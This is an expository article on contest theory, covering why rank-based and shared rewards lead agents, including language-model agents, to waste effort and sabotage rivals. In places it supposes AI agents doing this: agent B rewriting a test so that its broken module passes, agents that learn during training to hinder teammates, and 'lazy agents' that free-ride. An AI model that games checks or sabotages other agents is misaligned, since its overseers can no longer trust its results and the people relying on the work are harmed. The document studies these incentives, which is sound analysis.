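# How reward rules make agents waste effort on contests and sabotage one another

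## Contests, sabotage and the ways of rewarding a group

In a contest, agents spend resources they cannot recover in order to win a prize or a larger share of one. Elections, lawsuits, patent races, promotion rounds and football matches are all contests. Economists have studied them for about sixty years, mostly among workers, firms and lobbyists. Computer scientists now face the same problem when they train several AI programs on one task or set them to work side by side. An agent is whoever or whatever makes the choices, such as a salesman, a team, or a language-model agent, which is a large language model that acts over many steps with tools and messages. Whoever sets the rewards wants the group to produce a lot, but some ways of dividing a reward also give members a reason to hinder one another.

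Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests*, stresses that winners and losers alike forfeit what they put into a contest. A defeated litigant, for example, still owes the lawyers. The prize can also be shared. In the models that the survey *The theory of contests* covers, the same number can represent a contestant's chance of winning the whole prize or the share of it that the contestant receives. Three colleagues who split a fixed bonus according to their results are therefore in a contest, just as three runners racing for a single prize are.

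Effort is whatever an agent spends to improve its own chance or result, whether or not it is admirable, so it includes a lobbyist's dinners as well as a programmer's late evenings. Sabotage is a costly act that an agent takes to improve its own standing by lowering a rival's result. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, was among the first economists to build sabotage into a model of pay. His definition covered any costly action by which one worker harms another's output, without reference to motive. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, added that the saboteur expects to gain.

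### Three agents, one piece of software, five ways to pay

Suppose that agents A, B and C build a piece of software for a client. Without sabotage, A finishes five modules, B four and C one, and the client values the ten at $12,000. The agents share a code repository, so B could slip a fault into a library that A relies on and prevent A from finishing two modules. Those two are minor, and the client still values the remaining eight at $10,800. B's pay then depends on the reward rule as follows, before counting B's time and the risk of discovery.

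| Reward rule | B's pay if B leaves A alone | B's pay if B damages A's work |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 to the agent with the most modules | $0 | $12,000 |
| $6,000, $4,000 and $2,000 by rank | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| The client's payment, in proportion to modules | $4,800 | $5,400 |
| The client's payment, in equal shares | $4,000 | $3,600 |
| $4,000 to anyone who finishes three modules | $4,000 | $4,000 |

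With a single fixed prize, any increase in B's chance of winning lowers the combined chances of A and C. Payment by rank weakens this conflict but does not remove it. Both schemes are tournaments, that is, contests in which rewards depend on the order of the agents' results and not on their size. A would receive the same $6,000 for beating B by one module or by ten. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) presents a model in which the prize gap, the difference between what the winner and the loser receive, motivates effort. The paper uses this idea to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills do not. The president's salary acts as a prize that keeps all the more junior managers working hard.

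One reason to pay by rank is that seeing who did better is often easier than measuring how much each person did. Another is that rank cancels out luck that affects everyone equally. If a faulty compiler slows all three agents by the same amount, their order stays the same. Green and Stokey (1983) proved in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* that tournaments beat individual contracts when such common shocks are large enough. Lazear and Rosen showed that, for workers who do not mind risk, rank pay leads to the same efficient effort as a piece rate (a fixed sum per unit produced). But the workers in their model can only invest in their own skill, and they do so before they know whom they will face, so they cannot use B's second way to win, sabotage. Lazear added sabotage eight years later and concluded that some narrowing of pay differences is efficient.

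Whether proportional sharing turns teammates into rivals depends on how the value of the joint result responds to each contribution. In the example, B gains $600 because B's share grows from two fifths to a half while the client's payment shrinks by only a tenth. If the lost modules had been worth as much as the others, the payment would have dropped to $9,600 and B would have ended with $4,800, as before. If the product could not have worked without them, B would have lost money. When the sum to be divided is fixed in advance, proportional sharing always makes teammates rivals, because a larger share for one agent leaves less for the others.

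Equal sharing removes the rivalry, since B loses $400 by harming A. It also weakens the reason to work, because whoever writes a further module of average value receives only $400 of the $1,200 it brings the group. Free-riding means contributing too little because most of the benefit goes to others. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, identified free-riding and competition as the new features of incentives when there are many agents instead of one. Experiments disagree on whether sharing or competition produces more. Freeman, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers*, paid pairs of Chinese students for a simple task on a screen. Pairs on equal shares clearly outproduced pairs in which the winner took everything, and did about as well as pairs on a piece rate. The partners could not harm each other, so sabotage cannot explain the gap. An earlier experiment,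 *Productivity under Group Incentives* (Nalbantian and Schotter, 1997), found that schemes based on relative performance did better than group targets. After five decades of theory, Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, still conclude that either approach can be right, depending on the organisation.

Under a fixed standard, B's pay depends only on B's own modules. Green and Stokey remark that competing in a tournament resembles being judged against a random standard, the opponent's output. The trouble with tournaments is that B may be able to lower that standard. But a fixed standard requires someone to measure each agent's work separately, which is awkward when modules depend on one another, and bad luck common to all agents lowers everyone's pay. The rule is also safe only while the standard stays fixed, because resetting it to the group's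 average makes the agents rivals again.

### Rivalry and access

A reward rule can give B a motive to harm A, but B also needs a way to do it. If A, B and C each worked on a sealed copy of the repository, B could overtake A for the $12,000 prize only by writing two more modules. Lazear suggested keeping contestants physically apart for this reason. Amegashie reports Lazear's observation that AT&T, before its break-up, usually chose its president from the heads of its subsidiaries. Candidates who shared a head office apparently had more chances to undermine one another.

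Isolation also prevents agents from helping each other. The same repository access that lets B break A's library lets B repair it, and a group whose members cannot change each other's work loses most of the benefit of being a group.

Rivalry can also arise without a financial incentive. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment by Charness and colleagues in which participants earned a fixed wage. Some still paid to impair others' performance when they could see their ranking and had the means to do so. An organiser who equalises pay but publishes a league table may therefore remove less of the motive for sabotage than it seems.

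### What a group can lose

The first possible loss is effort that serves only to win. Suppose A, B and C each spend $3,000 worth of time polishing demonstrations for the judge who awards the $12,000 prize. Dissipation is the share of a prize's value that the contestants together spend competing for it, here three quarters. How much of that is waste depends on what the effort produces. In the research that Gordon Tullock began in 1967 with his work on lobbying for government favours, the effort produces nothing of use to anyone else, whereas in Lazear and Rosen's tournaments it produces the firm's output. Most real cases lie between the two. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of employees who work hard for a promotion but also spend time flattering the superior who decides it. They conclude that sabotage can do some good where effort is pure waste, because it discourages that effort.

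The damage from sabotage is a separate loss. Under the rank rule, B gains $2,000 by destroying software worth $1,200 to the client, and the time B spends on the fault is also wasted. Agents who expect sabotage also work less hard, because a rival may spoil the result, and spend time on defences. The most able may decline to take part.

A group also loses when free-riding or rivalry keeps useful work from being done. An agent paid by rank, for example, has little reason to answer a colleague's question. In a survey of Australian employees by Drago and Garvey, cited by Amegashie and also by Chowdhury and Gürtler, people helped one another less when promotion brought larger gains. Chowdhury and Gürtler take this as evidence that sabotage matters in practice, because they treat sabotage as the opposite of help. That inference seems too strong. Declining to help takes no effort and seldom breaks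 a rule, while sabotage takes effort and carries risk, so many people may withhold help but never commit sabotage. The distinction is less clear when sharing information is part of the job. One Microsoft engineer reported that, under the company's ranking system for staff reviews, colleagues openly sabotaged each other's efforts, and that holding back information was a subtle way to do it.

### Cheating, punishment and spite

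Cheating is one of several kinds of bad behaviour that look like sabotage from outside. A cheat falsifies its own result. For example, agent B might rewrite a test so that its broken module passes, which raises B's rank without affecting A's work. An act can be both cheating and sabotage. In one story, the boxer Sonny Liston put a banned substance on his gloves that stung the young Muhammad Ali's eyes, which broke the rules and also lowered his opponent's performance.

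Punishment harms someone for breaking a norm or acting unfairly, and the punisher often expects no material benefit. Those in power can make punishment hard to distinguish from sabotage by writing the norm themselves. Chowdhury and Gürtler count the Burmese junta's "punishment" of the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi as sabotage of a political rival. Spite, which they call nastiness, is harm for its own sake. Researchers study it with games in which players can destroy other people's money without gaining anything.

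Motives are hard to observe, but one way to distinguish sabotage from spite is to remove whatever the agent would gain from the harm, including any visible ranking. Sabotage should then stop, while spite should continue. With language-model agents, error must also be ruled out, since an agent may overwrite a teammate's file because it misread an instruction. A single incident rarely shows which explanation is right, and comparing how often the damage occurs under different reward rules is much more informative.

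### Equilibrium, and why a training reward can stand in for pay

Game theorists predict what agents will do by looking for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each agent, such that no agent could do better by changing only its own. Lazear and Rosen solve their tournament this way, with each worker choosing the best investment given the other's best investment. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. If all three agents polish demonstrations for the judge, none can safely stop alone, although all would gain if they stopped together. Agents can also reach an equilibrium through repeated trial and adjustment rather than reasoning, which is one reason the idea applies to programs as well.

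Reinforcement learning is a form of such trial and adjustment. The program acts, a formula or a judge returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure alters the program to make well-rewarded actions more likely. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2018) compares the rule that generates these numbers to a contract between a principal, who wants something done, and the agent who does it. The ideal contract would specify the right reward in every circumstance, but real contracts have gaps, and designers likewise misspecify reward functions unintentionally. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) turns this comparison into an optimisation problem with a language model as the agent.

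Unlike pay, which a worker already wants before signing a contract, training reward shapes the program's dispositions. These may persist after training ends and the reward stops, so a program that learned to hinder its rivals could keep doing so where nothing rewards it. Telling a finished model that the best performer will win a bonus is a different intervention, so experiments that do this do not test quite the same thing as experiments that reward a model during training.

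Training a team also requires credit assignment, a rule that turns a joint result into a reward or training signal for each agent. Credit assignment is difficult even with one agent. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software-repair set-up in which an agent took about 64 turns per task. If the only feedback is success or failure at the end, one wrong step at turn three gets the same penalty as dozens of correct steps after it. With several agents, each one's actions also change what the others go on to do. Only four of the 56 core methods in Zhang's survey address the multi-agent case.

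The simplest way to reward a group is a common reward, which gives every agent the same signal based on the joint result. It has the same weakness as an equal share. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that training under a common reward updates all agents as if they had contributed equally, even when one does most of the work. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes "lazy agents" that contribute little and rely on others as a persistent problem. Difference rewards and Shapley values are attempts to reward each agent for what it adds.

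### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical models show what a reward rule would lead to if agents pursued only the reward, and laboratory experiments test whether people behave that way. Sheremeta (2018) explains in *Experimental Research on Contests* that an experimenter can assign the rule and record effort, whereas in ordinary life people choose which contests to enter and an observer sees only performance, which mixes effort with ability and luck. But the stakes in experiments are usually small and the tasks artificial. Sheremeta also reports that participants commonly spend well above the equilibrium level, although most predictions about the direction of change hold up. The models therefore predict the direction of a change in behaviour better than its size.

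Real saboteurs hide what they do, so when Chowdhury and Gürtler surveyed the field in 2015, they found almost no direct evidence of sabotage outside sport. In sport, referees record fouls and leagues change their rules on known dates. Fouls are an imperfect measure of sabotage, since some are just clumsy, but the stakes are real and the players are experts.

In experiments with language-model agents, a researcher can log every message and file change, then rerun the same scene after changing one line of the reward rule. The results may depend on the wording of the instructions, though, and may not hold for the next generation of models. Trials of credit assignment in training can show whether dividing the reward more finely produces a better team, but a trial that reports only the team's success rate cannot show whether teammates harmed each other. Simulations of rules for deployed agents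 let designers test permissions and penalties before anything real is at risk, but their accuracy depends on their assumptions about how the agents will respond.

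## Theory: how much agents spend fighting over a fixed prize

Most of the theory rests on a formula that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. One of n agents will win a prize of value V. Agent i spends effort xᵢ, counted in the same units as the prize, and loses it whatever the outcome. Its chance of winning is

pᵢ = xᵢ^r / (x₁^r + x₂^r + … + xₙ^r)

The exponent r, the contest's decisiveness, determines how strongly a lead in effort raises the chance of winning. With r = 1 the contest is a raffle, and an agent that holds 30 of the 40 tickets wins 75% of the time. With r = 2 the same three-to-one lead wins 90% of the time, and with r = 0 effort makes no difference. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes Bitcoin mining among its applications. Mining is close to a pure raffle, since a miner's chance of earning the next block equals its share of the computing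 power.

The formula can be derived from a contest decided partly by luck. *A partially exclusive rent-seeking contest* (Leppälä, 2021) multiplies each agent's xᵢ^r by a random shock and gives the prize to the agent with the highest result. If the shocks follow a Fréchet distribution, which produces occasional very large values, the chances of winning are exactly those given by Tullock's formula. A low r therefore describes a contest in which luck often outweighs effort.

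### The equilibrium step by step

An agent's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the prize, minus its effort. If S stands for the sum of the other agents' xⱼ^r, agent i's payoff is

V · xᵢ^r / (xᵢ^r + S) − xᵢ

More effort is worthwhile as long as one extra unit raises the expected prize by more than one. At the best choice the gain and the cost are equal, which means that

V · r · xᵢ^(r−1) · S / (xᵢ^r + S)² = 1

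Now suppose the agents are identical and all spend the same amount x. Then S is (n−1)x^r and the bracket is n·x^r. Most of the powers of x cancel, leaving r(n−1)V / (n²x) = 1, and so

x = r(n−1)V / n²

Together the n agents spend r(n−1)V/n. The dissipation rate is the fraction of the prize's value that they use up, which is r(n−1)/n. The results for a prize worth 100 are as follows.

| Decisiveness r | Agents | Each spends | All spend | Average profit of each |
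|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 4.5 | 45 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 1 | 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 33.3 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

Two agents in a raffle each stop at 25 because spending either more or less would lower their average profit. One more unit would raise an agent's chance of winning by 0.98 percentage points, which is worth slightly less than the unit. Spending one unit less would save 1 but reduce the agent's average winnings by 1.02. Both would be better off spending 5 each, since their chances would still be even and their average profit would be 45. But an agent whose rival spends 5 does best by spending about 17, which wins 77% of the time and leaves an average profit of 60.

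Each additional contestant makes the others spend less, but total spending rises. If the $12,000 contest in which agents A, B and C polished demonstrations worked like this raffle, each agent would spend about $2,667 worth of time, and together they would use up two thirds of the prize's value.

### Very decisive contests and the all-pay auction

The formula fails once r is larger than n/(n−1), because each agent's average profit, V/n minus its spending, is then negative. The limit is 2 for two agents, 1.5 for three and about 1.1 for ten. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) work through the two-agent case in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*. With r = 3, the formula would have each agent spend 75 for an even chance of winning 100. Either would do better by spending nothing. The other could then win with a very small amount, which would give the first a reason to spend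 again, so no pair of fixed amounts is stable.

That leaves an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which agents choose their spending at random, with probabilities such that no rival can gain by choosing differently. Baye and his co-authors proved that total spending in equilibrium cannot exceed the value of the prize on average. Some earlier readers of Tullock had taken his formula at face value and concluded that contestants could regularly spend more than that. But any agent can avoid a loss by spending nothing, so no agent accepts an average loss. Since the agents' combined profit is the prize minus their total spending, that spending cannot exceed the prize on average.

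In a single contest, the agents' total spending can exceed the prize, and often does. *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (Ewerhart, 2014) calculates the probabilities for two agents. With r = 2.5 and a prize of 100, each agent spends about 56 with a probability of 89%, about 7 with a probability of 9%, and smaller sums otherwise. In roughly four contests out of five, both choose 56 and together spend about 111. Amounts between 7 and 56 are a poor choice because they are too small to beat a rival who spends heavily and larger than necessary against one who spends little. Ewerhart calls this the cost of being "halfhearted".

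As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, where the highest bid wins and every bidder pays. *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) shows that fixed bids are unstable here too, since a slightly higher bid always beats the leading one. In the paper's symmetric equilibrium, the probability that an agent bids no more than x is (x/V)^(1/(n−1)). With two agents, every bid between 0 and 100 is equally likely. A bid of 30 then wins 30% of the time, so it brings in 30 on average, which equals its cost. Every other bid in that range also breaks even on average. With ten agents, about 60% of bids are below 1, while a few are very large.

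Average total spending equals the prize in both cases. Total spending in a raffle depends heavily on the number of agents, but in an all-pay auction two agents are enough for full dissipation. Hillman and Samet noted that if dissipation is complete, an economist can infer the social cost of a contest from the value of the prize, without records of what the contestants spent.

They also note exceptions. Agents who dislike risk bid less, and a minimum bid lowers total spending because sometimes nobody bids and the prize goes unclaimed. With two agents, a prize of 100 and a minimum bid of 20, each agent doesn't bid a fifth of the time, and total spending averages 96. With very many agents, the average falls to 80.

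Some agents may also compete while others stay out. With three agents and r = 1.8, for example, two can spend 45 each while the third stays out, and none gains by changing its choice. Predictions are harder still when r differs between agents. When only a few agents have an r between 1 and 2, He and colleagues give fast methods for finding an equilibrium in fixed amounts or showing that none exists. With many such agents, the problem can be too hard for a computer to solve, and real agents may then have trouble reaching an equilibrium.

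### What keeps spending below the value of the prize

Rising costs of effort can limit how much of the prize agents use up. Suppose an agent's chance of winning is proportional to its effort x, but the cost of that effort is x^γ, with γ above 1, so that each further hour is more tiring than the last. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) gives the dissipation rate as (1/γ)(n−1)/n. With γ = 2, ten agents use up 45% of the prize, compared with 90% when γ = 1, and the share never exceeds half however many agents compete. Rising costs have the same effect as low decisiveness, because doubling an agent's spending no longer doubles its chance.

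Frankel and Kartik show that making the task harder need not reduce waste in contests where agents compete to prove their ability. In their model, each agent knows its own ability, performing takes effort, and the prize goes to whoever appears ablest. To stand out, an agent must perform at a level that would take a slightly weaker rival too much effort to copy. A harder exam lowers everyone's performance, but deterring weaker rivals from copying takes as much effort as before.

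If all abilities between zero and a maximum are equally common, n agents waste a share (n−1)/(n−1+σ) of the expected prize, where σ is the percentage by which the cost of a given performance falls when ability rises by one percent. If doubling one's ability halves the cost (σ = 1), ten agents waste 90%, the same as in Tullock's raffle. If it cuts the cost to an eighth (σ = 3), they waste 75%. Fewer competitors or more prizes also reduce the waste. In Tullock's raffle, unlike here, luck gives weaker efforts some chance of winning, so agents gain less from straining for the last bit of performance.

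Inequality between agents also holds spending down. Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, prove that in a raffle with m active agents, dissipation cannot exceed (m−1)/m and reaches that level only if they are all equally efficient. If one of two agents gets four times as much out of each unit of effort, both spend 16 on a prize of 100, instead of 25, and the stronger wins 80% of the time. Weak agents may give up altogether. Three agents who are twice as efficient as the rest are enough to drive the rest out, while with an edge of 10% it takes about a dozen. But if many equally strong agents are at the top, they will still use up nearly the whole prize.

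Entry costs keep the number of agents small, but they can also be a loss themselves. In a raffle, each of n agents makes an average profit of V/n² before entry costs. If entering costs 5 and the prize is 100, four agents enter, because a fifth agent would cut the average profit to 4. The four spend 75 on the contest and 20 on entry, for a total loss of 95. Counting only the contest spending would miss about a fifth of that loss. Barriers such as personal connections or an incumbent's position, which Hillman and Samet mention, can exclude agents without each newcomer having to pay.

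In contests of several rounds, an early win discourages the loser. Take a best-of-three match in which each round is a raffle and the match is worth 100. If the agents have one win each, the last round is an ordinary contest in which each agent spends 25 and expects a profit of 25. In the second round, the leader therefore stands to gain 75 by winning (100 instead of 25), and the trailing agent only 25 (25 instead of nothing). The leader spends about 14 and the other about 5. Over the whole match, the two agents together spend 64 on average, compared with 50 in a single-round contest. Extra rounds therefore add to the waste, but discouragement keeps the total well below 100.

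Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, ask whether total spending would approach the full prize of 100 if the match were long enough. It does not in best-of-K matches, or in tugs-of-war in which an agent must get a certain number of wins ahead. The order of wins is irrelevant in these formats, so an early win never loses its value and the trailing agent eventually stops trying. If the prize instead goes to the first agent with K wins in a row, one defeat wipes out any lead, so the trailing agent always has something to fight for. For large K, almost the whole prize is then used up. A tug-of-war that returns to the start at random moments has the same result. Rules that make leads fragile therefore keep a contest exciting but also increase spending. Spending comes close to the full prize only if both agents are almost certain to be in a nearly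 hopeless position at some point.

### Overconfidence

All these limits assume agents judge their chances correctly. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) drops that assumption. In its model, every agent believes its own effort counts λ > 1 times as much as it does, but sees its rivals' efforts accurately. In a raffle, each agent then spends λ(n−1)V/(λ+n−1)².

With two agents, overconfidence lowers spending. If the prize is 100 and λ = 2, each spends 22 instead of 25, because both think they are comfortably ahead and see little reason to spend more. With many agents, moderate overconfidence raises spending. Each agent knows that it is more likely to lose than to win, but overestimates how much a little more effort would improve its chances. Five agents who judge their chances correctly spend 80 in total on the same prize. At λ = 1.53 they spend 100, although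 none of them puts its chance of winning above 28% (the true figure is 20%). At λ = 4 they spend 125.

When more than four overconfident agents compete, their total spending can exceed the value of the prize on average. The proof that rules this out for agents who judge their chances correctly does not apply, because each overconfident agent expects a profit and so keeps competing at a loss. Overconfidence also attracts more entrants, and in some cases it drives out agents who judge their chances correctly. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris suggest that overconfidence may explain part of the overspending that experimenters observe in groups of three or more, but not in pairs.

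### The Tullock paradox

Lobbying, which the theory was first developed to explain, does not seem to fit it. Observers usually find that lobbyists spend far less than the favours at stake are worth, a puzzle known as the Tullock paradox. Marginal Revolution's *The Tullock paradox* (2006) quotes an estimate by the economist Thomas Stratmann that $192,000 in contributions from the American sugar industry in 1985 decided a vote in the House of Representatives. The subsidies that followed were worth over $5 billion in five years, so the contributions came to less than 0.004% of their value.

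One explanation is that money buys little influence. *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, reports that only one in four earlier studies supports the popular belief that contributions buy legislators' votes. After allowing for differences between constituencies and between legislators, the paper finds little relationship between money and votes. It also finds that giving rises with income, as spending on ordinary consumer goods does. In Tullock's formula, r would then be close to zero for campaign money, and predicted spending would be very low. But this explanation is inconsistent with Stratmann's estimate, in which a small sum decided a valuable vote.

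Leppälä proposes a different explanation, that lobbies are often not direct rivals. For example, a steel tariff and a farm subsidy can both pass. In his model, a lobby gets what it wants if its performance is within a set fraction of the best lobby's. Suppose ten lobbies each want a favour worth 100. If only one can succeed, they spend 90 in total, or 90% of what the government gives away. If the rule is loose enough for five to succeed on average, each lobby spends 25. Together they spend 250 and the favours granted are worth 500, so the loss is larger even though the dissipation rate falls to 50%.

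Agents may also stay out of a contest. Parisi (2013) argues in *The Political Advocacy Paradox* that when strong contestants would together spend more than a favour is worth, sensible agents leave, and some favours then attract no contestants. This would explain why political participation looks erratic and why spending is low. Other authors listed by Leppälä point to unequal stakes, aversion to risk or loss, status quo bias, and agreements to limit spending among lobbies that meet repeatedly.

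Measurement may explain part of the gap. The sugar figure covers one industry's contributions in one year and leaves out its lobbyists' salaries, while the $5 billion covers five years. Leppälä notes that indirect estimates of total lobbying effort are consistently higher than direct counts. Better records would probably narrow the gap, though hardly by the factor of 26,000 that full dissipation would require in the sugar case. The paradox is stronger evidence against Hillman and Samet's shortcut of estimating the loss from the size of the prize than against Tullock's formula, which allows spending anywhere from nothing to the whole prize, depending on r and on who takes part. That flexibility is also a weakness, because nobody can observe r directly in politics.

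### When the spending is waste

Society loses the resources people spend fighting over a prize, but not the prize itself, which only changes owners. Econlib illustrates this with the theft of cash from a parked car. The thief gains what the victims lose, but the thief's time and tools could have produced something. Potential victims also spend resources protecting themselves, which the contestants' spending does not include. By the same reasoning, a bribe to an official is a transfer, but the hours a lobbyist spends arranging it are a loss to society.

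If each dollar of effort brings other people v dollars of benefit, the net loss is total spending multiplied by (1−v). For Tullock's lobbyists v is zero, so everything they spend is lost. Suppose the demonstrations that A, B and C polish help the client use the software, and this help is worth 40 cents for every dollar of time. Then $4,800 of the $8,000 they spend is wasted. If v is above 1, the contest creates more value than it uses up, and an employer would want dissipation to be high. For sabotage v is negative, so the loss is greater than the spending.

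Effort that produces nothing directly can still be useful if it reveals who is good at what. Frankel and Kartik examine a labour market in which firms invest more in workers they believe are able. If workers put effort into signalling their ability, firms invest in the right people. If nobody signals, workers save that effort, but firms have to treat everyone as average. Which is better depends mainly on how much workers differ. In one version of the model, a worker of twice the ability is worth four times as much and can send the same signal with a quarter of the effort. Signalling then uses up half of the gain from being recognised. It is better than no signalling only if the standard deviation of ability is larger than its mean, which requires a few workers to be far abler than the rest.

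## Theory: why rewards by rank make sabotage pay

In Tullock's contest, an agent can improve its chances of winning only by increasing its own effort, but colleagues competing for a promotion can usually sabotage each other too. To work out when they would, economists add sabotage to Lazear and Rosen's tournament model.

### Effort in a tournament

Two agents each produce an output equal to their effort plus luck, and the one with the larger output receives the winner's prize. If they work equally hard, each wins half the time. A little extra effort changes the result only when luck would otherwise have left the agent just behind, so its value depends on how common near-ties are. The measure of this is g(0), the probability density, at zero, of the difference between the two agents' luck. Each agent works until

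prize gap × g(0) = marginal cost of effort

The left-hand side, t, is the strength of the tournament, meaning the amount that one more dollar of output adds to an agent's expected pay. Suppose the effect of luck on each agent's output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $500. An extra $100 of output then raises the chance of winning by 5.6 percentage points, which is worth $100 if the prize gap is $1,772. At that gap, t = 1, and agents work exactly as hard as they would on a piece rate that paid them the full value of their output. If luck mattered twice as much, near-ties would be half as common, and the prize gap would have to double to keep t at 1. Lazear and Rosen also point out that a tournament needs a fair amount of luck. With very little, no pair of fixed efforts is stable, as in Tullock's most decisive contests.

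Piece rates work as well as tournaments for workers who do not mind risk, so the case for tournaments depends on how hard output is to measure and on luck that affects all the contestants. Firms can count what a salesman sells, so they usually pay salesmen by output. They cannot easily measure what each candidate for chief executive would add to profits, so they compare the candidates' records in lower posts.

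Shared luck includes the state of the market and a supervisor who marks everyone too harshly. A piece rate exposes workers to both shared luck and their own. A tournament removes the shared luck but adds the rival's luck, so it reduces risk only if shared luck varies more than individual luck. When workers share no luck, a fixed standard exposes each of them to half the variance that a tournament would.

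### Adding sabotage

An agent can improve its rank either by producing more or by reducing its rival's output. In the example, destroying $100 of the rival's output raises an agent's chance of winning by the same 5.6 percentage points as producing $100 more. An agent therefore sabotages until the marginal cost of sabotage equals the gain in its chance of winning multiplied by the prize gap. Chowdhury and Gürtler use this condition to sort the remedies for sabotage into those that lower the gain and those that raise the cost.

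A simple case shows how much is at stake. Let each agent's output be its own effort e, minus the rival's sabotage s, plus luck, with everything measured in thousands of dollars. Effort costs e²/2 and sabotage costs ks²/2, so destroying a given amount of the rival's output costs k times as much as producing that amount oneself. The marginal costs are e and ks. Setting both equal to t gives

e = t and s = t/k

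Both agents do the same, so each still wins half the time. Neither gains from the sabotage, but an agent that stopped alone would win less often. The surplus per agent, which is output minus the costs of effort and sabotage, is

t − t/k − t²/2 − t²/(2k)

This is largest at t = (k−1)/(k+1). For k = 3 the results per agent are as follows.

| Strength t | Effort adds | Sabotage destroys | Cost of both | Surplus |
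|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $250 | $83 | $42 | $125 |
| 0.5 | $500 | $167 | $167 | $167 |
| 0.75 | $750 | $250 | $375 | $125 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $333 | $667 | $0 |

If sabotage were impossible, full strength (t = 1) would be best and would leave a surplus of $500. With sabotage at k = 3, full strength leaves no surplus. The employer does best by halving the prize gap from $1,772 to $886, which leaves $167. A piece rate would still produce the full $500, because nobody on a piece rate gains by harming a colleague. Measuring each agent's output is therefore worth up to $333 per agent. When k is 1 or less, agents destroy at least as much as they produce, and no tournament is worth running.

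Lazear used this kind of reasoning to explain why firms compress pay. He argued that when workers' rewards depend on comparisons with each other, smaller pay differences make them less uncooperative. This supports small gaps among people who compete with one another, but not necessarily across the whole firm. Personnel managers often say that equal pay keeps the peace, but Lazear doubted that it raises morale, since better workers may resent it.

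Some sabotage is inevitable in the worked example because agents lose almost nothing by committing a small first act. If even a minor act could end a career, they might not sabotage at all. In *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) study two agents whose sabotage scales down the rival's performance instead of subtracting from it. Evenly matched agents can then compete at full strength, provided that they lose enough by sabotaging or that sabotage has little enough effect. Otherwise the best pay gap is smaller, and an employer should tolerate some sabotage only if agents lose little by committing it but it does little damage.

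### Whom saboteurs attack

With three or more contestants, a saboteur has to choose a target. Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, found that abler members of an organisation face more attacks. Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, explains that sabotaging one rival is useful only if the saboteur also beats everyone else. Attacking the strongest rival therefore helps more than attacking the weakest, because the saboteur would probably beat the weakest anyway but would often lose to the strongest.

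In one of his examples, sabotage costs as much as work, and two able agents compete with a third whose costs are twice as high. If the prize leads the able agents to produce $1,000 each, the third produces $500. Sabotage then destroys $583 of each able agent's output but only $83 of the third's, leaving all three at $417. Agents shift their attacks towards the leader until nobody leads, so luck alone decides who wins. If luck plays a large enough part in the contest, this holds until the third agent's costs are two and a half times those of the others. Beyond that point, the able agents keep an advantage even though they receive all the sabotage.

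The able agents have little reason to enter the contest. Each spends $625 on work and sabotage, while the third spends about $312 for the same chance of the prize. If the able agents have comparable offers elsewhere, they may leave, and the firm will then certainly promote a less able agent. A fixed payment for taking part could keep them, but the firm would overpay everyone else. Münster shows that this problem disappears if the cost of effort rises very steeply, because able agents then work only slightly harder than the others, at a much lower cost.

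In a contest with several rounds, able agents can stay in and hide their strength. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe models by Gürtler and Münster in which an early lead attracts sabotage later, so agents work less at the start. If being attacked also hurts them personally, they may help a rival or spoil their own work to avoid leading. Rivals have no reason to sabotage an agent they can no longer catch, since doing so wouldn't change the result.

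The strongest rival is not always the main target:

- An agent may be an easy victim. Newcomers who depend on colleagues for information are one example in Münster's paper, and they suffer more sabotage and win less often.
- An able worker may also be an able saboteur. In Chen's model, attacks fall on agents who are good at working relative to their skill at sabotage.
- In a contest between teams, Gürtler found that attacking the weakest member can do the most damage. This happens when teammates depend on each other's work and each member's extra effort adds less and less.
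- In a knockout contest, the ablest player may sabotage the stronger of the two players in the other semi-final, hoping to meet the weaker one in the final. Amegashie and Runkel obtained this result in a model where players can harm only future opponents.

### Whether saboteurs reach the top

Lazear called agents who sabotage readily hawks and the others doves. As Amegashie reports, he warned that hawks will fill the senior posts where promotion depends on winning. He therefore suggested that bonuses for individual results may suit senior managers better than pay based on comparisons between them.

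Klunover (2020), in *Nice guys don't always finish last*, reaches the opposite conclusion for a knockout tournament. Each semi-final matches a hawk, who is willing to sabotage, with a dove, who refuses to on principle. A hawk's victim can cancel out the damage by working harder, so every final is even. But sabotage takes effort, so reaching the final is worth slightly less to a hawk than to a dove, and the doves try harder in the semi-finals. In an example with a prize of 80, a dove wins the tournament with a probability of 53%.

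The advantage is small, and in Klunover's other example it is only half a percentage point. It also depends on each unit of effort being equally hard, however much an agent has already done. A tired victim might not be able to make up the damage, which would make Lazear's warning more plausible. Still, Klunover's result shows that being willing to sabotage isn't always an advantage when rivals expect it and can compensate.

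### Why more rivals mean less sabotage

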